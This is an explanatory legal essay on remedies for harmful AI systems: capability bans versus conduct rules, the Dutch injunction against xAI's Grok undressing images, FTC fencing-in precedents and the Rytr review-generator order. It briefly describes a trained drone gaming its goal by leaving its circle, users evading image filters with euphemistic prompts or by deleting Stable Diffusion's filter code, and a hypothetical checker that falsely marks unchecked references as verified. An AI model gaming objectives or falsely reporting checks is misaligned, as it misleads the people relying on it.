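# Capability bans and conduct rules as remedies for harmful AI systems

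## The choice between restricting a capability and restricting conduct

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, a court or regulator can try to prevent a repetition by restricting either the system's capabilities or people's conduct. A capability is something the system can do, whether or not anyone has asked it to. Conduct is what people and companies do with the system, and for what purpose. A capability restriction removes or disables an ability, or keeps it off the market, whatever the user's purpose. A conduct restriction leaves the ability in place and forbids certain acts. Governments made the same choice long before AI. They restrict the chemicals used to make nerve gas, but they allow the sale of kitchen knives and punish stabbings.

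The choice arises, for example, with a photo editor that can undress the person in a picture. Around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users of the social media platform X could edit pictures posted there with Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images over eleven days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The companies limited image generation to paying users on 9 January and announced technical blocks later that month. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online abuse, sued them. It showed that it could still use Grok to turn a photograph of a real person into a sexualised video on 9 March, the same day the companies' lawyers denied in writing that Grok allowed this. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim judgment of 26 March 2026* forbade xAI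 to generate or distribute images that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, up to €10 million.

### The range of remedies

The Dutch order is one of several remedies a court or legislature could apply to such an editor. The table lists them roughly from broadest to narrowest. The developer is the company that builds the model, and the deployer is a business or public body that uses the system under its own authority.

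| Remedy | Effect on the photo editor | Whom it binds | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the model | The trained model disappears, with everything else it could do | Developer | After a violation, to prevent the next |
| Remove the ability | The model remains but can no longer make convincing nudes | Developer | Before harm |
| Ban the product | Nobody may offer the editor | Developer and sellers | Before harm |
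| Ban the feature | The product stays on sale without the editing tool | Developer or deployer | Before harm |
| Require safeguards | The tool stays if the company takes reasonable steps against undressing | Developer or deployer | Before harm, with repairs after reported misuse |
| Limit who may use it | Only subscribers, verified adults or approved professionals get access | Developer or deployer, and through them the user | Before harm |
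| Punish the misuse | The editor stays as it is | User | After harm, though the threat may deter |

Deleting a model, a remedy the US Federal Trade Commission has used against several companies, destroys its good and bad abilities together. Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, call the permanent shutdown of a system the "robot death penalty" and would reserve it for rare cases where the system does more harm than good and no less intrusive remedy exists. A developer can instead remove a single ability by changing the model's training data. OpenAI, for instance, filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2, as Anderljung and Hazell (2023) note in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*.

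The last row of the table holds the user responsible for the harm. xAI took this approach in July 2026, when it sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, points out that xAI was also defending itself against lawsuits that sought to hold the company responsible. In Amsterdam, too, the companies argued that the user makes the image and Grok is only the tool. The judge held that this did not matter for an injunction. xAI controls what Grok can do, so it is the right party to prevent the images, whether or not it is also liable for them.

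People who intervene early against misuse have less information about it. Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain in which someone acquires the means and carries out the misuse, harm follows, and others respond. A police officer at the end of the chain can look at an AI-generated picture, ask who is in it and find out whether that person agreed. An engineer who removes a model's ability to make such pictures has none of this information. Anderljung and Hazell therefore expect later interventions to be more precisely targeted, and they favour restricting capabilities chiefly where later interventions would fail, where the harm is very large, or where the restriction hardly affects lawful use. Their example of the first condition is nuclear weapons, which are so difficult to defend against that states try to stop others from acquiring them at all.

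### Orders against one company and rules for everyone

Debates about AI bans often fail to distinguish an order against one company after a violation from a general rule that binds everybody. Courts issue orders, and in many countries some agencies do too. An agency is a government body that investigates companies and brings charges under particular laws, such as those on consumer protection or privacy. An injunction is a court's order to do something or to stop doing it. In the United States, a person who disobeys one risks punishment for contempt of court; the Dutch judge used daily penalties to enforce the injunction. A preliminary injunction, such as the Dutch one, is provisional and comes before any full trial. A consent order is an order that a company accepts to settle an agency's charges, usually without admitting them. Its terms can be very detailed because the company has agreed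 to them.

A general rule applies to companies whether or not they have already committed a violation. The European Union bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026), and the ban binds even firms that no court has found at fault. Minnesota has a similar law, the first of its kind in the United States. In September 2026, a federal judge left it in force while xAI's constitutional challenge continues (Nieuws.nl, *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota*, 2026).

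A company facing a court order can object that the terms go further than its violation warrants, and the court can check them against a record of what the company did. A company facing a general rule has to attack the rule itself, which the legislature must write for products it has not seen. An order also does not bind competitors, so if xAI switches off Grok's editor, a rival may keep offering its own until someone sues it or a general rule covers it. Lemley and Casey add a complication specific to software. A court's power generally stops at the parties to the case, but a company can push an update to every copy it has sold, so an order against the maker may disable a device belonging to a customer who never had a hearing.

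### Why remedies made for people fit machines badly

Lemley and Casey point out that an injunction against a machine is an order to some person to change its code, and the person in court may be unable to do so. The owner of a system often has neither the skill nor the right to alter it, and can only stop using it or ask the vendor to change it.

Even a developer in court has to translate rules into code. People read exceptions into a rule. A driver who hears "don't cross the double yellow line" understands that swerving to avoid a child is allowed, and no sensible officer would write a ticket for it. A programmer has to write that exception down, decide whether it also covers adults, dogs and squirrels, and decide how much risk of a head-on collision each of them justifies. An American court cannot avoid this problem by ordering the company to obey the law, because an injunction has to state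 specifically what the defendant must do. Lemley and Casey imagine an order to stop a car whenever the chance that a pedestrian is about to enter the intersection exceeds 0.2 percent.

Systems that learn from data add a further difficulty. Engineers once trained a drone to stay inside a circle and fly towards the centre, but near the edge it would turn and leave. Whenever it had left the circle in tests, someone had switched it off and carried it back inside, so leaving had become the quickest way to the middle. An order that specifies a result can go wrong similarly. Suppose a court tells a company that its program for predicting reoffending must ignore gender. Men reoffend much more often than women, so the program now overestimates the risk women pose by rating them on the average for both groups. If the court forbids the use of race, the program may rely on a substitute such as the street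 where a person grew up.

Lemley and Casey did see one advantage in machines, which is that "the robot will obey" once someone has translated the injunction into code. The Grok case counts against this for generative models. The companies told the Amsterdam District Court that guaranteeing complete compliance was technically impossible, but also that their safeguards made it impossible to produce the forbidden images of children, a contradiction the judge noticed. When a system's output varies with every request, a court may order a result that no engineer can guarantee, and must then decide how much failure to tolerate. Courts should still follow Lemley and Casey's practical advice to name the result, leave the method to the company, and allow time for testing, since hurried code may cause new harm.

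### Overbreadth, evasion and enforceability

Overbreadth is the degree to which a remedy stops lawful or useful activity along with the harm. The word has its ordinary sense here, not the narrower one it has in American free-speech law. In early 2023, for example, DALL-E 2's filter against harmful pictures blocked a harmless request for "Joe Biden announcing his campaign, wearing a funny hat".

Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to put numbers on the problem, as the product of two ratios:

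- Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on the misuses caught ÷ average effect on the uses caught)

The harm a restriction prevents for each unit of benefit lost is the product of two ratios: the value ratio, which is the total harm from abuse divided by the total benefit from lawful use, and the targetedness ratio, which is the share of abuse stopped divided by the share of lawful use stopped. Suppose an image editor serves a hundred lawful requests for every abusive one, and an abusive request does fifty times as much harm as a lawful one does good. The value ratio is 0.5. Withdrawing the editor stops every request, so the targetedness ratio is 1 and the product is 0.5, which means the ban destroys twice as much benefit as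 it prevents harm. A filter that stops 60 per cent of the abusive requests and 2 per cent of the lawful ones has a targetedness ratio of 30, and the product is 15. The formula favours a complete ban on DeepNude, an application made for undressing people in pictures, because it has hardly any lawful use. Nobody has reliable figures for most real systems, and people disagree about what counts as harm, so the formula is better at identifying the source of a dispute than at settling it.

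The calculation also assumes that people stopped by the remedy give up. They could instead evade it, continuing the harm by changing the product, the supplier, the country or the description of the act. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a user who cannot get a violent picture by asking for one and instead asks for a horse lying in "a puddle of red liquid". Changing the supplier is just as easy where there are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. An order against xAI does not affect a website that runs one.

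A rule is enforceable if an authority can detect a breach and make the responsible person stop. Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the first day of the ban. Many of the sites' operators appeared to rely on a checkbox where users confirm that the person pictured has consented. The reporters tested ten sites with a computer-generated face to avoid abusing a real person's photograph, and six produced a nude image for free. The test could not prove a breach, because the ban protects identifiable people and the face belonged to nobody. An inspector who may not upload real victims' photographs would have the same problem.

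### Where the line blurs

The distinction between capability and conduct is less clear than the definitions suggest, partly because one ability can serve many purposes. In 2021 two researchers changed MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for new drugs, to favor toxic molecules instead of penalizing them. Within hours, the program had generated over 40,000 toxic candidates on an ordinary 2015 laptop, some with a higher predicted lethality than the nerve agent VX, according to Anderljung and Hazell. The same ability to predict toxicity keeps poisons out of the search for medicines, so a developer who removed it to prevent misuse would also remove a safety check.

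"Capability" may also refer to the model, the product or the user. A model's capability lies in its trained parameters. A product combines the model with filters and an interface, and may do less than the model can. What a user can achieve also depends on access, skill and other means. For example, someone with a list of toxins still needs ingredients and a laboratory to make them. When the companies limited Grok's image generation to subscribers, they took the ability away from everyone else without changing the model. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter that blocked certain pictures the model could make, but a user could disable the filter by deleting a few lines of code.

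Every legal rule, including a ban on sale, addresses somebody's conduct, because a court cannot give orders to a model. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that developers may go on building the technical ability to generate or manipulate images; the prohibition concerns what they put on the market and what deployers do. It is more useful to classify a rule by whether a person with a lawful purpose can still use the capability. After a ban on sale most people cannot, so the ban works as a capability restriction even though it is written as a conduct rule.

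Several remedies fall between restricting a capability and restricting conduct. A safeguard duty, under which a company may offer a system only if it takes reasonable steps against a named misuse, regulates the company's conduct but usually also prevents some legitimate uses, because filters make mistakes. Lawmakers must also decide what happens when those steps fail. In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), AlgorithmWatch argued that a company with appropriate measures in place should not be held responsible for third parties who get around them, and was particularly concerned about open-source developers. Access limits allow some people to use a capability and deny it to others, as when a drug-design service blocks highly toxic compounds but lets approved researchers study antidotes. Geofences in commercial drones restrict flight by location, so a drone can fly elsewhere but hovers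 at the edge of a forbidden zone.

How much the Dutch order restricts in practice depends on what Grok can check. The order only forbids xAI to undress people who live in the Netherlands and have not consented. Grok checks neither residence nor consent, and Offlimits (2026) concluded that xAI may no longer offer the function anywhere in the world. The judge did not write that, and xAI could in principle keep the function by verifying both facts. Until it can do so, xAI must switch the function off worldwide to comply, even though the order protects only residents of the Netherlands.

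## How far a remedy may reach beyond the violation

The Dutch order against xAI affects lawful uses of Grok as well as unlawful ones, and a company in that position will argue that the remedy goes too far. American courts have heard this argument for almost a century, mostly in cases about ordinary goods such as coats, flour and shaving cream. Most of these cases involve the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. If the FTC finds a violation, it can issue a cease-and-desist order telling the company to stop, and the company can ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

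An order's breadth matters because a breach is expensive. In 1938, Congress added civil penalties for each breach (Villafranco and deLorimier, *FTC Consumer Protection Orders*, 2025). If an order covers lawful conduct, a company can owe penalties for something its competitors are still free to do.

### The Alpacuna coat

The main test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacob Siegel Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1946). The company made overcoats of alpaca, mohair, wool and cotton and sold them as "Alpacuna". The FTC found that the name led many buyers to expect fleece from the vicuna, an animal whose wool is rare and expensive, though the coats contained none. The company had argued before a regional appeals court, in the Third Circuit's *Jacob Siegel Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1945), that most customers had never heard of the vicuna and that the rest would not expect to find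 its fleece in a $40 coat.

The FTC ordered the company to stop using the name, or any other word that suggested vicuna. Commissioner Freer dissented, pointing out that the company had used the name for more than thirteen years and that the name was a valuable asset. He did not find the evidence of deception clear enough to justify a ban. The Third Circuit judges also thought the ban "far too harsh", but believed only the FTC could change the remedy.

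The U.S. Supreme Court held that judges can modify an FTC remedy but should rarely do so. Congress made the FTC the expert on remedies, so a court should interfere only if the FTC's choice has "no reasonable relation to the unlawful practices found to exist". But an agency should not destroy a valuable trade name "if less drastic means will accomplish the same result". The company was already using labels that read "Alpacuna Coat—contains no vicuna", yet nothing showed that the commissioners had considered whether such wording would be enough. The Court therefore sent the case back for them to decide, without applying the reasonable-relation test. According to the Second Circuit's *Elliot Knitwear, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1959), the FTC then allowed the name wherever a clear list of the coat's fibres appeared beside it.

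Under *Jacob Siegel*, a judge who would have chosen a milder remedy must still uphold the FTC's choice if it bears a reasonable relation to the violation. But the judge cannot defer to a decision that the FTC never made, so the commissioners must first consider whether a milder remedy would work. A company that wants a narrow order should propose one early, in terms specific enough that the FTC has to answer.

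It is uncertain how far this duty extends beyond trade names. The Court said it framed the question this way because trade names are valuable business assets. A software feature can also be a valuable asset, and may have cost far more to create, but its owner would have to persuade a court to extend the rule by analogy.

### When a disclosure is enough

Two earlier cases show when a milder remedy is enough. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Royal Milling Co.* (1933), the U.S. Supreme Court considered several Nashville businesses that called themselves milling companies but ground no wheat. They bought flour and blended it. They offered to print "Not Grinders of Wheat" on their bags and letterheads, but the FTC ignored the offer and banned the names, one of which dated from 1902. The Court agreed that the names were deceptive but held that the FTC had gone too far, since a few qualifying words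 would correct the false impression and let the businesses keep their names.

A year later, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Algoma Lumber Co.* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an FTC order that barred Pacific coast lumber companies from using the word "white" for a yellow pine they sold as "California white pine". Real white pine lasts longer and cost more, and builders and architects had bought the wrong wood. The companies replied that they had adopted the name more than thirty years earlier without meaning to deceive anyone. Under the order, they could still sell the wood, and they had an alternative name because producers of more than half of it already sold it as "pondosa pine".

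The Second Circuit reconciled these decisions by asking whether a disclosure would contradict the name. "White pine, not made of white pine" contradicts itself, so the seller must stop using the name. "Alpacuna, contains no vicuna" does not, because the invented name only hints at the missing fibre. The court applied this reasoning to "Cashmora", a brand of angora and lambswool sweaters that cost about a third as much as cashmere. The label already listed the fibres, and the court thought that adding "contains no cashmere" might be a sufficient remedy.

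The same question can arise with software. Suppose a company sells "human-checked translation" that no human checks. No footnote can correct that description, but the company can drop the word "human-checked" and keep selling machine translation. Even in *Algoma Lumber*, the harsher of the two precedents, the remedy banned a false description and left the product on the market.

### Fencing-in

An order that forbids only the exact violation is easy to evade, so regulators often add fencing-in terms. These forbid lawful or untested conduct close to the violation, to keep the company from repeating it in another form.

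The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that Ruberoid, a large maker of roofing materials, had charged competing customers different prices. Every difference it found was 5 per cent or more, but its order banned differences of any size. The Supreme Court upheld the order in *Federal Trade Commission v. Ruberoid Co.* (1952), writing that the FTC need not "confine its road block to the narrow lane the transgressor has traveled". If the order had banned only differences of 5 per cent or more, Ruberoid could have continued with differences of 4.9 per cent. The FTC had also found that very small differences affected competition, and Ruberoid had offered no evidence against this. The order was less broad than it looked, because the statute allowed price differences that reflected costs or matched a competitor's offer, and the Court read those exceptions into the order.

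In *Federal Trade Commission v. National Lead Co.* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court went further and allowed an order against a practice that can be lawful. Makers of lead pigments had begun meeting in Chicago in 1933 and agreed to divide the country into zones and charge every customer in a zone the same price. The FTC banned the conspiracy and also forbade each company, acting alone, to use zone pricing that systematically matched its competitors' prices. The companies objected that a seller may lawfully set zone prices independently.

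The Court upheld the restriction because zone pricing was easy to manipulate, the industry had used it for almost 25 years, and its originator had already broken antitrust law. It wrote that companies caught violating the law "must expect some fencing in". But the restriction was fairly narrow. It was temporary and covered only one pricing method, and a company breached it only if its prices matched those of its competitors as a result of that method, so a seller could still use zones in other ways.

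The closest parallel to a choice between capability and conduct is *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965). Colgate had made three television commercials in which its shaving cream appeared to soften sandpaper so that a razor could shave it clean at once. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted that real sandpaper needed about 80 minutes of soaking, and that the "sandpaper" on screen was plexiglass with sand stuck to it. An appeals court rejected the FTC's first order, which could be read as a ban on every undisclosed prop in television advertising. The revised order forbade Colgate to present a test as proof of a claim while secretly using a prop.

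The revised order allowed the technique but forbade a deceptive use of it. An advertiser could still film actors enjoying mashed potato that looked like ice cream, as long as the potato wasn't used as proof of the ice cream's quality. The Court upheld this order, including its extension to "any product" that Colgate advertised, because a company that had used the same trick in three commercials might well use it again for something else. Justice Harlan, joined by one colleague, disagreed and wanted the FTC to find a pattern of misrepresentation before imposing so broad an order.

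Appeals courts have since turned this reasoning into three factors: how serious and deliberate the violation was, whether the company has committed earlier violations, and how easily it could transfer the practice to other products. In *Sears, Roebuck & Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1982), for example, Sears had claimed in advertisements that its dishwasher made it unnecessary to rinse dishes first, although the machine's own manual advised rinsing them. The Ninth Circuit upheld an order that also covered other major home appliances. Judges weigh the factors together, so strong evidence on one can make up for weak evidence on another.

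The transferability factor concerns the deceptive practice, not the AI model involved. A false accuracy claim is easy to repeat for another product, whether or not the products share a model. That supports an order about accuracy claims but gives little reason to take the model away from the company. A regulator could easily misapply the factor by concluding that, because a language model can do thousands of things, any violation involving the model transfers to all its uses.

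Fencing-in terms are now a normal part of FTC consent orders, according to Villafranco and deLorimier. These orders are weak evidence of what a court would allow, because a company may accept a broad term to avoid bad publicity or an expensive lawsuit. Since 1995, FTC orders have generally lasted twenty years. Villafranco and deLorimier, who defend companies against the agency, consider this far too long for industries that change quickly and suggest five years as one alternative. They have an interest in shorter orders, but their point is serious for AI, because a term that describes a distinct product today may describe most office software before the order expires.

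### Unrelated conduct, vague terms and lawful speech

A remedy that reaches beyond the violation still has to stay close to it. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *National Labor Relations Board v. Express Publishing Co.* (1941), a San Antonio newspaper publisher had met its journalists' union but refused to negotiate in good faith. The National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency that protects the right to organise, ordered the publisher to bargain and not to interfere "in any manner" with its employees' rights under the labour statute.

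The Court rejected the blanket term because the publisher had otherwise left the union alone. An agency may forbid other violations only if they resemble the one it found, or if the company's past conduct suggests that it will commit them. Otherwise, a publisher that once refused to bargain might face contempt proceedings years later because a supervisor advised someone not to join a union. The U.S. Supreme Court (1960) applied the same limit to an order that protected the staff of "any other employer", because the evidence showed coercion at one telephone company and not a scheme against all telephone companies.

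An order must also be clear enough to obey. *Express Publishing* requires "reasonable specificity" about what the company must do or avoid. Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure similarly requires an injunction to describe the forbidden or required acts in reasonable detail. In *LabMD v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit applied this principle to a data security order. A file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients had leaked from a medical laboratory through file-sharing software, and the FTC ordered the laboratory to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. The judges held that the order was unenforceable because it did not tell the laboratory to stop any specific act, so a court dealing with an alleged breach would have had to invent the standard.

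An order can meet this standard without being perfectly precise. In the shaving cream case, the appeals court objected that the words "test, experiment or demonstration" in the revised order were too unclear to apply. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the terms were "as specific as the circumstances will permit", and that a company deliberately going close to the line risks crossing it. Colgate could also ask the FTC in advance whether a planned commercial would comply.

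In AI cases, the need for clear terms can favour the broader remedy. An order to "switch off the image generator" is easy to understand and check. An order to "take reasonable steps to prevent deceptive images" stops much less lawful activity, but it is vague in a way that resembles the order in *LabMD*. A regulator that wants a narrow order must therefore do more technical work to identify the particular claim, setting or output it forbids.

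Free-speech law also limits how far an injunction may reach. *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994) concerned an injunction against anti-abortion protesters at a Florida clinic. The Supreme Court held that an injunction that restricts speech without regard to its content may burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest. It upheld a 36-foot zone that kept protesters away from the clinic's entrances and driveway, but struck down a 300-foot zone in which they could not approach patients without an invitation. The test is stricter than the one for comparable general laws, partly because a judge can easily use an order against particular people to censor them.

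The Constitution does not protect misleading commercial advertising, so an order against false claims rarely restricts protected speech. A court may still narrow such an order. In *POM Wonderful v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order against a seller of pomegranate juice that had exaggerated its health benefits, but reduced the number of clinical trials the company needed before claiming that a product treats or prevents disease. The FTC had required two. The court required only one, because a single good trial might support a truthful claim that consumers would want to hear. An order to withdraw a writing or drawing tool would raise a larger question, because it would also burden customers who use the tool for lawful expression and have deceived nobody. Courts have yet to settle how *Madsen* applies to such an order.

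### Who chooses the remedy after Intuit

The lenient standard of *Jacob Siegel* depends on the FTC choosing the remedy. The Fifth Circuit's decision in *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026) takes that choice away from the FTC in some cases. Intuit had advertised a version of its TurboTax tax software as free for "simple tax returns", which most American taxpayers do not have. The FTC found this deceptive and barred Intuit for twenty years from advertising "any goods or services" as free unless it met detailed conditions. The order therefore also covered Intuit's unrelated products, such as email marketing software.

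The Fifth Circuit called the order "remarkably broad" but cancelled it for a different reason. It held that a claim of deceptive advertising is so similar to the common-law claims of fraud and deceit that a federal court must decide it, rather than an agency judge. It therefore did not decide whether the order was too broad or too vague. If the FTC pursues the case in court, the order's scope and length will be open to dispute again, and the FTC will have to explain why it needs an order at all, since Intuit stopped running the advertisements years ago.

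The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told Congress in June that it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. It noted that the ruling covers only deceptive advertising and leaves the FTC free to sue in court. It also suggested that nobody had yet fully argued the important difference between a penalty and an order to stop, so the government may contest the issue in another case.

The ruling directly binds only the federal courts of Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Its practical reach is wider, because a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, as California-based Intuit did. In a lawsuit, the judge chooses the remedy and the FTC has to prove that it is necessary, so a company can contest the breadth of an order without first overcoming deference to the agency. But Villafranco and deLorimier point out that federal court orders have no automatic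 expiry date, so a company that escapes a twenty-year order may end up with a permanent one. The decision probably matters less for consent orders, since the Fifth Circuit distinguished earlier cases in which the parties had agreed to let an agency decide.

### Three orders against an invented seller

Imagine a company called Larkfield that sells file storage together with five generative AI tools. Four of them draft letters, summarise documents, translate and make pictures. The fifth is a reference checker, which writes a note on each reference in a report. Larkfield advertises that the checker compares every reference with the original publication, but it looks up only one in five and puts a green tick beside the rest. Of Larkfield's 100,000 subscribers, 8,000 use the checker. The FTC could seek any of three orders.

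| Order | Terms | What subscribers keep |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the deception | Larkfield may not claim that a product has checked a reference, in advertising or with a tick, unless the product has compared it with the publication | All five tools |
| Drop the feature | Larkfield may not offer a reference checker | Four tools and file storage |
| Drop all generative tools | Larkfield may not offer any tool that generates text or pictures | File storage |

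The order to stop the deception plainly has a reasonable relation to the violation, and it needs the least evidence. The FTC must show what Larkfield claimed, how the checker works, and that the claim would matter to buyers. It does not need a consumer survey, because *Colgate-Palmolive* allows it to infer that such a claim matters. The terms are also specific enough, since an engineer can test whether the software retrieved a publication before it displayed a tick. An order to "make reasonable efforts to be accurate" would be open to the objection that succeeded in *LabMD*.

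The table's wording already includes some fencing-in, because it covers every Larkfield product. To justify that, the FTC should show that Larkfield could easily put the same false tick on its summaries or translations. Several advertisements with the same claim would help, as would internal messages in which managers discussed the unchecked references. If Larkfield removed the ticks before the case began, a court following *Intuit* would also want to know why they are likely to return.

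An order to drop the feature still has some relation to the violation, but the FTC would have to explain why honest labelling is not enough. Larkfield could remove the unearned ticks and say that the tool checks only some references, much as Jacob Siegel kept its coat's name by listing the fibres. Poor performance alone does not justify a ban, because a company may sell a weak product if it describes it truthfully. The FTC would need evidence that a correction would fail, such as user tests in which people trusted unchecked references despite a prominent warning, or proof that Larkfield had already broken an order to stop the deception. The FTC could strengthen its case by making the ban temporary, as in *National Lead*, and ending it once independent tests show that the ticks are accurate. It obtained a feature ban by consent from the AI writing service Rytr in 2024, but later set that order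 aside.

An order to drop all generative tools would take them away from 92,000 subscribers who never used the checker. The FTC would need evidence that connects every tool to the deception, such as false claims about all five or a plan to move the false tick to another product whenever a regulator intervened. Even that evidence would mainly support a wider ban on false claims, which is what the FTC imposed on Colgate. *Express Publishing* does not let an agency forbid unrelated violations merely because it has proved one, so an order against unrelated lawful activity would be hard to defend. The order would also stop customers from using the tools to write letters and make pictures, which raises the problem in *Madsen*. It would have to define "generative", too, since search, spelling correction and translation may all run on the same model. A court might accept such an order if all of Larkfield's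 products turned out to be fraudulent. On evidence of one deceptive feature, it would probably reject the order even under the reasonable-relation test.

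## Federal Trade Commission orders against AI products

The FTC has issued real orders like the broader ones against Larkfield. Since 2019 it has banned a feature of an AI writing tool, barred a pharmacy chain from one use of facial recognition, and made companies destroy trained models. The companies agreed to these terms, so no judge had to decide whether the terms were too broad. The arguments for and against them come mostly from legal scholars and from FTC commissioners, who disagreed with one another.

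### Rytr's review generator

Rytr sells a writing assistant with 43 tools for different kinds of text, such as emails, blog posts and search advertisements. In April 2021 it added one for testimonials and reviews. According to the FTC's *Complaint* of September 2024, a subscriber chose a tone, typed a few keywords and received up to three drafts, which contained details the subscriber had never supplied. One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the tool returned a review in which a dog owner described a pet that smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another user requested a review of a roof inspection, and the tool wrote it as if the reviewer were "a roofer by trade".

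Rytr charged $29 a month for unlimited output. Its records showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One produced over 39,200 in one month for "replica" designer handbags and watches, and another over 83,000 for packing and moving services. A third subscriber generated thousands for a business whose name matched the subscriber's email address.

The FTC charged that Rytr had supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, a theory under which a company breaks the law by giving others the tools to mislead consumers. It also charged that offering the review tool was an unfair practice. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if its benefits do not outweigh the injury. The FTC argued that shoppers cannot tell a convincing fake from a real review, so they waste money on poor products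 while honest sellers lose customers.

Rytr's settlement barred it for twenty years from advertising or selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington. The ban covered services dedicated to writing reviews or promoted for that purpose, but not general writing tools that can produce a review on request. Truth in Advertising's *The Growing AI Conundrum* pointed out that Rytr's other services could continue unchanged. The order therefore removed a feature but left the underlying model as able to write reviews as before. Other subscribers lost little, but anyone determined to fake reviews could easily turn to a general chatbot.

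### The dispute over lawful uses

Three of the five commissioners voted for the order. Their case depended on the factual claim that the tool had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use", meaning none or a trivial amount. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), Ferguson conceded that he might have supported the complaint if this were true, but he thought it implausible because people who find reviews hard to write can start from a machine's draft, correct what is wrong and publish an honest opinion. He added that if the tool were good only for fraud, the FTC should have been able to name one fake review published with its help, and it named none. Under the majority's theory, he argued, the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones would also be breaking the law, because someone might use their products to deceive.

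Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, focused on the benefits that the majority had left out. She argued that even a wrong draft can help. For example, a dog owner who reads that a shampoo reduces shedding may remember that the shedding got worse and add this to the review. She also doubted that Rytr meant people to post its drafts blindly, since it offered up to three versions to compare. Of the two dissenters, only she argued at length that the remedy was too broad. She wrote that even if the FTC had described a violation, it should not ban a useful service because some customers might misuse it.

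The two sides were partly counting different things. The majority counted drafts, most of which may well have come from a few very heavy users. Holyoak noted that the FTC had not said how many subscribers wrote only a handful. If 20,000 other subscribers had each drafted two honest reviews, the 24 heaviest users would still account for about six of every seven drafts, but more than 99 per cent of users would be honest. Such figures would justify limiting volume more readily than removing the feature. A cap of, say, twenty drafts a month would have stopped the subscriber with 39,200 handbag reviews and hardly affected anyone else. In a contested case, the FTC would have had good reason to consider such a cap, by analogy with the milder remedy in *Jacob Siegel*.

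### Why the FTC set the order aside

By December 2025 Ferguson chaired the FTC, which had only one other commissioner. In its AI Action Plan that July, the White House had told the agency to review its past orders and seek changes to any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC cancelled the Rytr settlement, with Rytr's consent, in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, on the ground that the original complaint had not described a violation of the law.

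The FTC has recognised at least three situations in which a supplier can be liable for providing the means of deception. Mufarrige (2026), who directs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, gave a precedent for each in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*.

- The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers. In *Regina Corp. v. FTC* (1963), a company had given retailers misleading price lists.
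- The product is inherently deceptive. The precedent is *Gellman v. FTC* (1961), one of many cases against makers of punchboards, which shops used to sell goods through illegal lotteries.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law. In *Waltham Watch Co. v. FTC* (1963), a company had licensed its famous trademark and knew from complaints that the licensees were using it to mislead buyers about who made the clocks.

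The FTC found that Rytr fitted none of these. Rytr had not written marketing material for anyone, and its tool could produce an honest first draft. The complaint mentioned the subscribers with thousands of reviews but never alleged that Rytr knew, or should have known, that they were deceiving people. The FTC also found that the unfairness charge failed because the complaint showed no likely injury and ignored the tool's benefits.

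The FTC's reasons for releasing Rytr from the order in 2025 concern whether the company broke the law. A court considers whether an order is reasonably related to a violation only after finding one, so the FTC did not decide whether a feature ban would be excessive against a company that had knowingly served fraudsters. Rytr agreed to its release, so nobody argued against it. A future FTC could bring a similar case and allege what the first complaint left out, for example that the company's staff had looked at the records and done nothing. A company resisting a feature ban in such a case would get more help from Holyoak's dissent, which addresses the remedy, than from the 2025 order.

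### Video recorders and file sharing

In his dissent, Ferguson relied on a copyright case about a product with both lawful and unlawful uses, *Sony Corp. of America v. Universal City Studios* (1984). Film studios had sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because its customers were copying television programmes. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Sony, holding that a company may sell a copying device if the device is capable of "substantial noninfringing uses". Most owners were recording programmes to watch later, which the Court considered lawful. Ferguson also pointed to a similar rule in patent law, which allows the sale of a part that is useful in an infringing machine if the part also has other uses.

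The suppliers lost in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster* (2005). Grokster and another company distributed free software that let people exchange files directly, mostly copyrighted music and films. The software also had lawful uses, but the companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a file-sharing service already in legal trouble over copyright, and their advertising revenue grew as people used the software more. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement, as shown by its words or other active steps. Failure to filter out infringing files would not by itself have made the companies liable.

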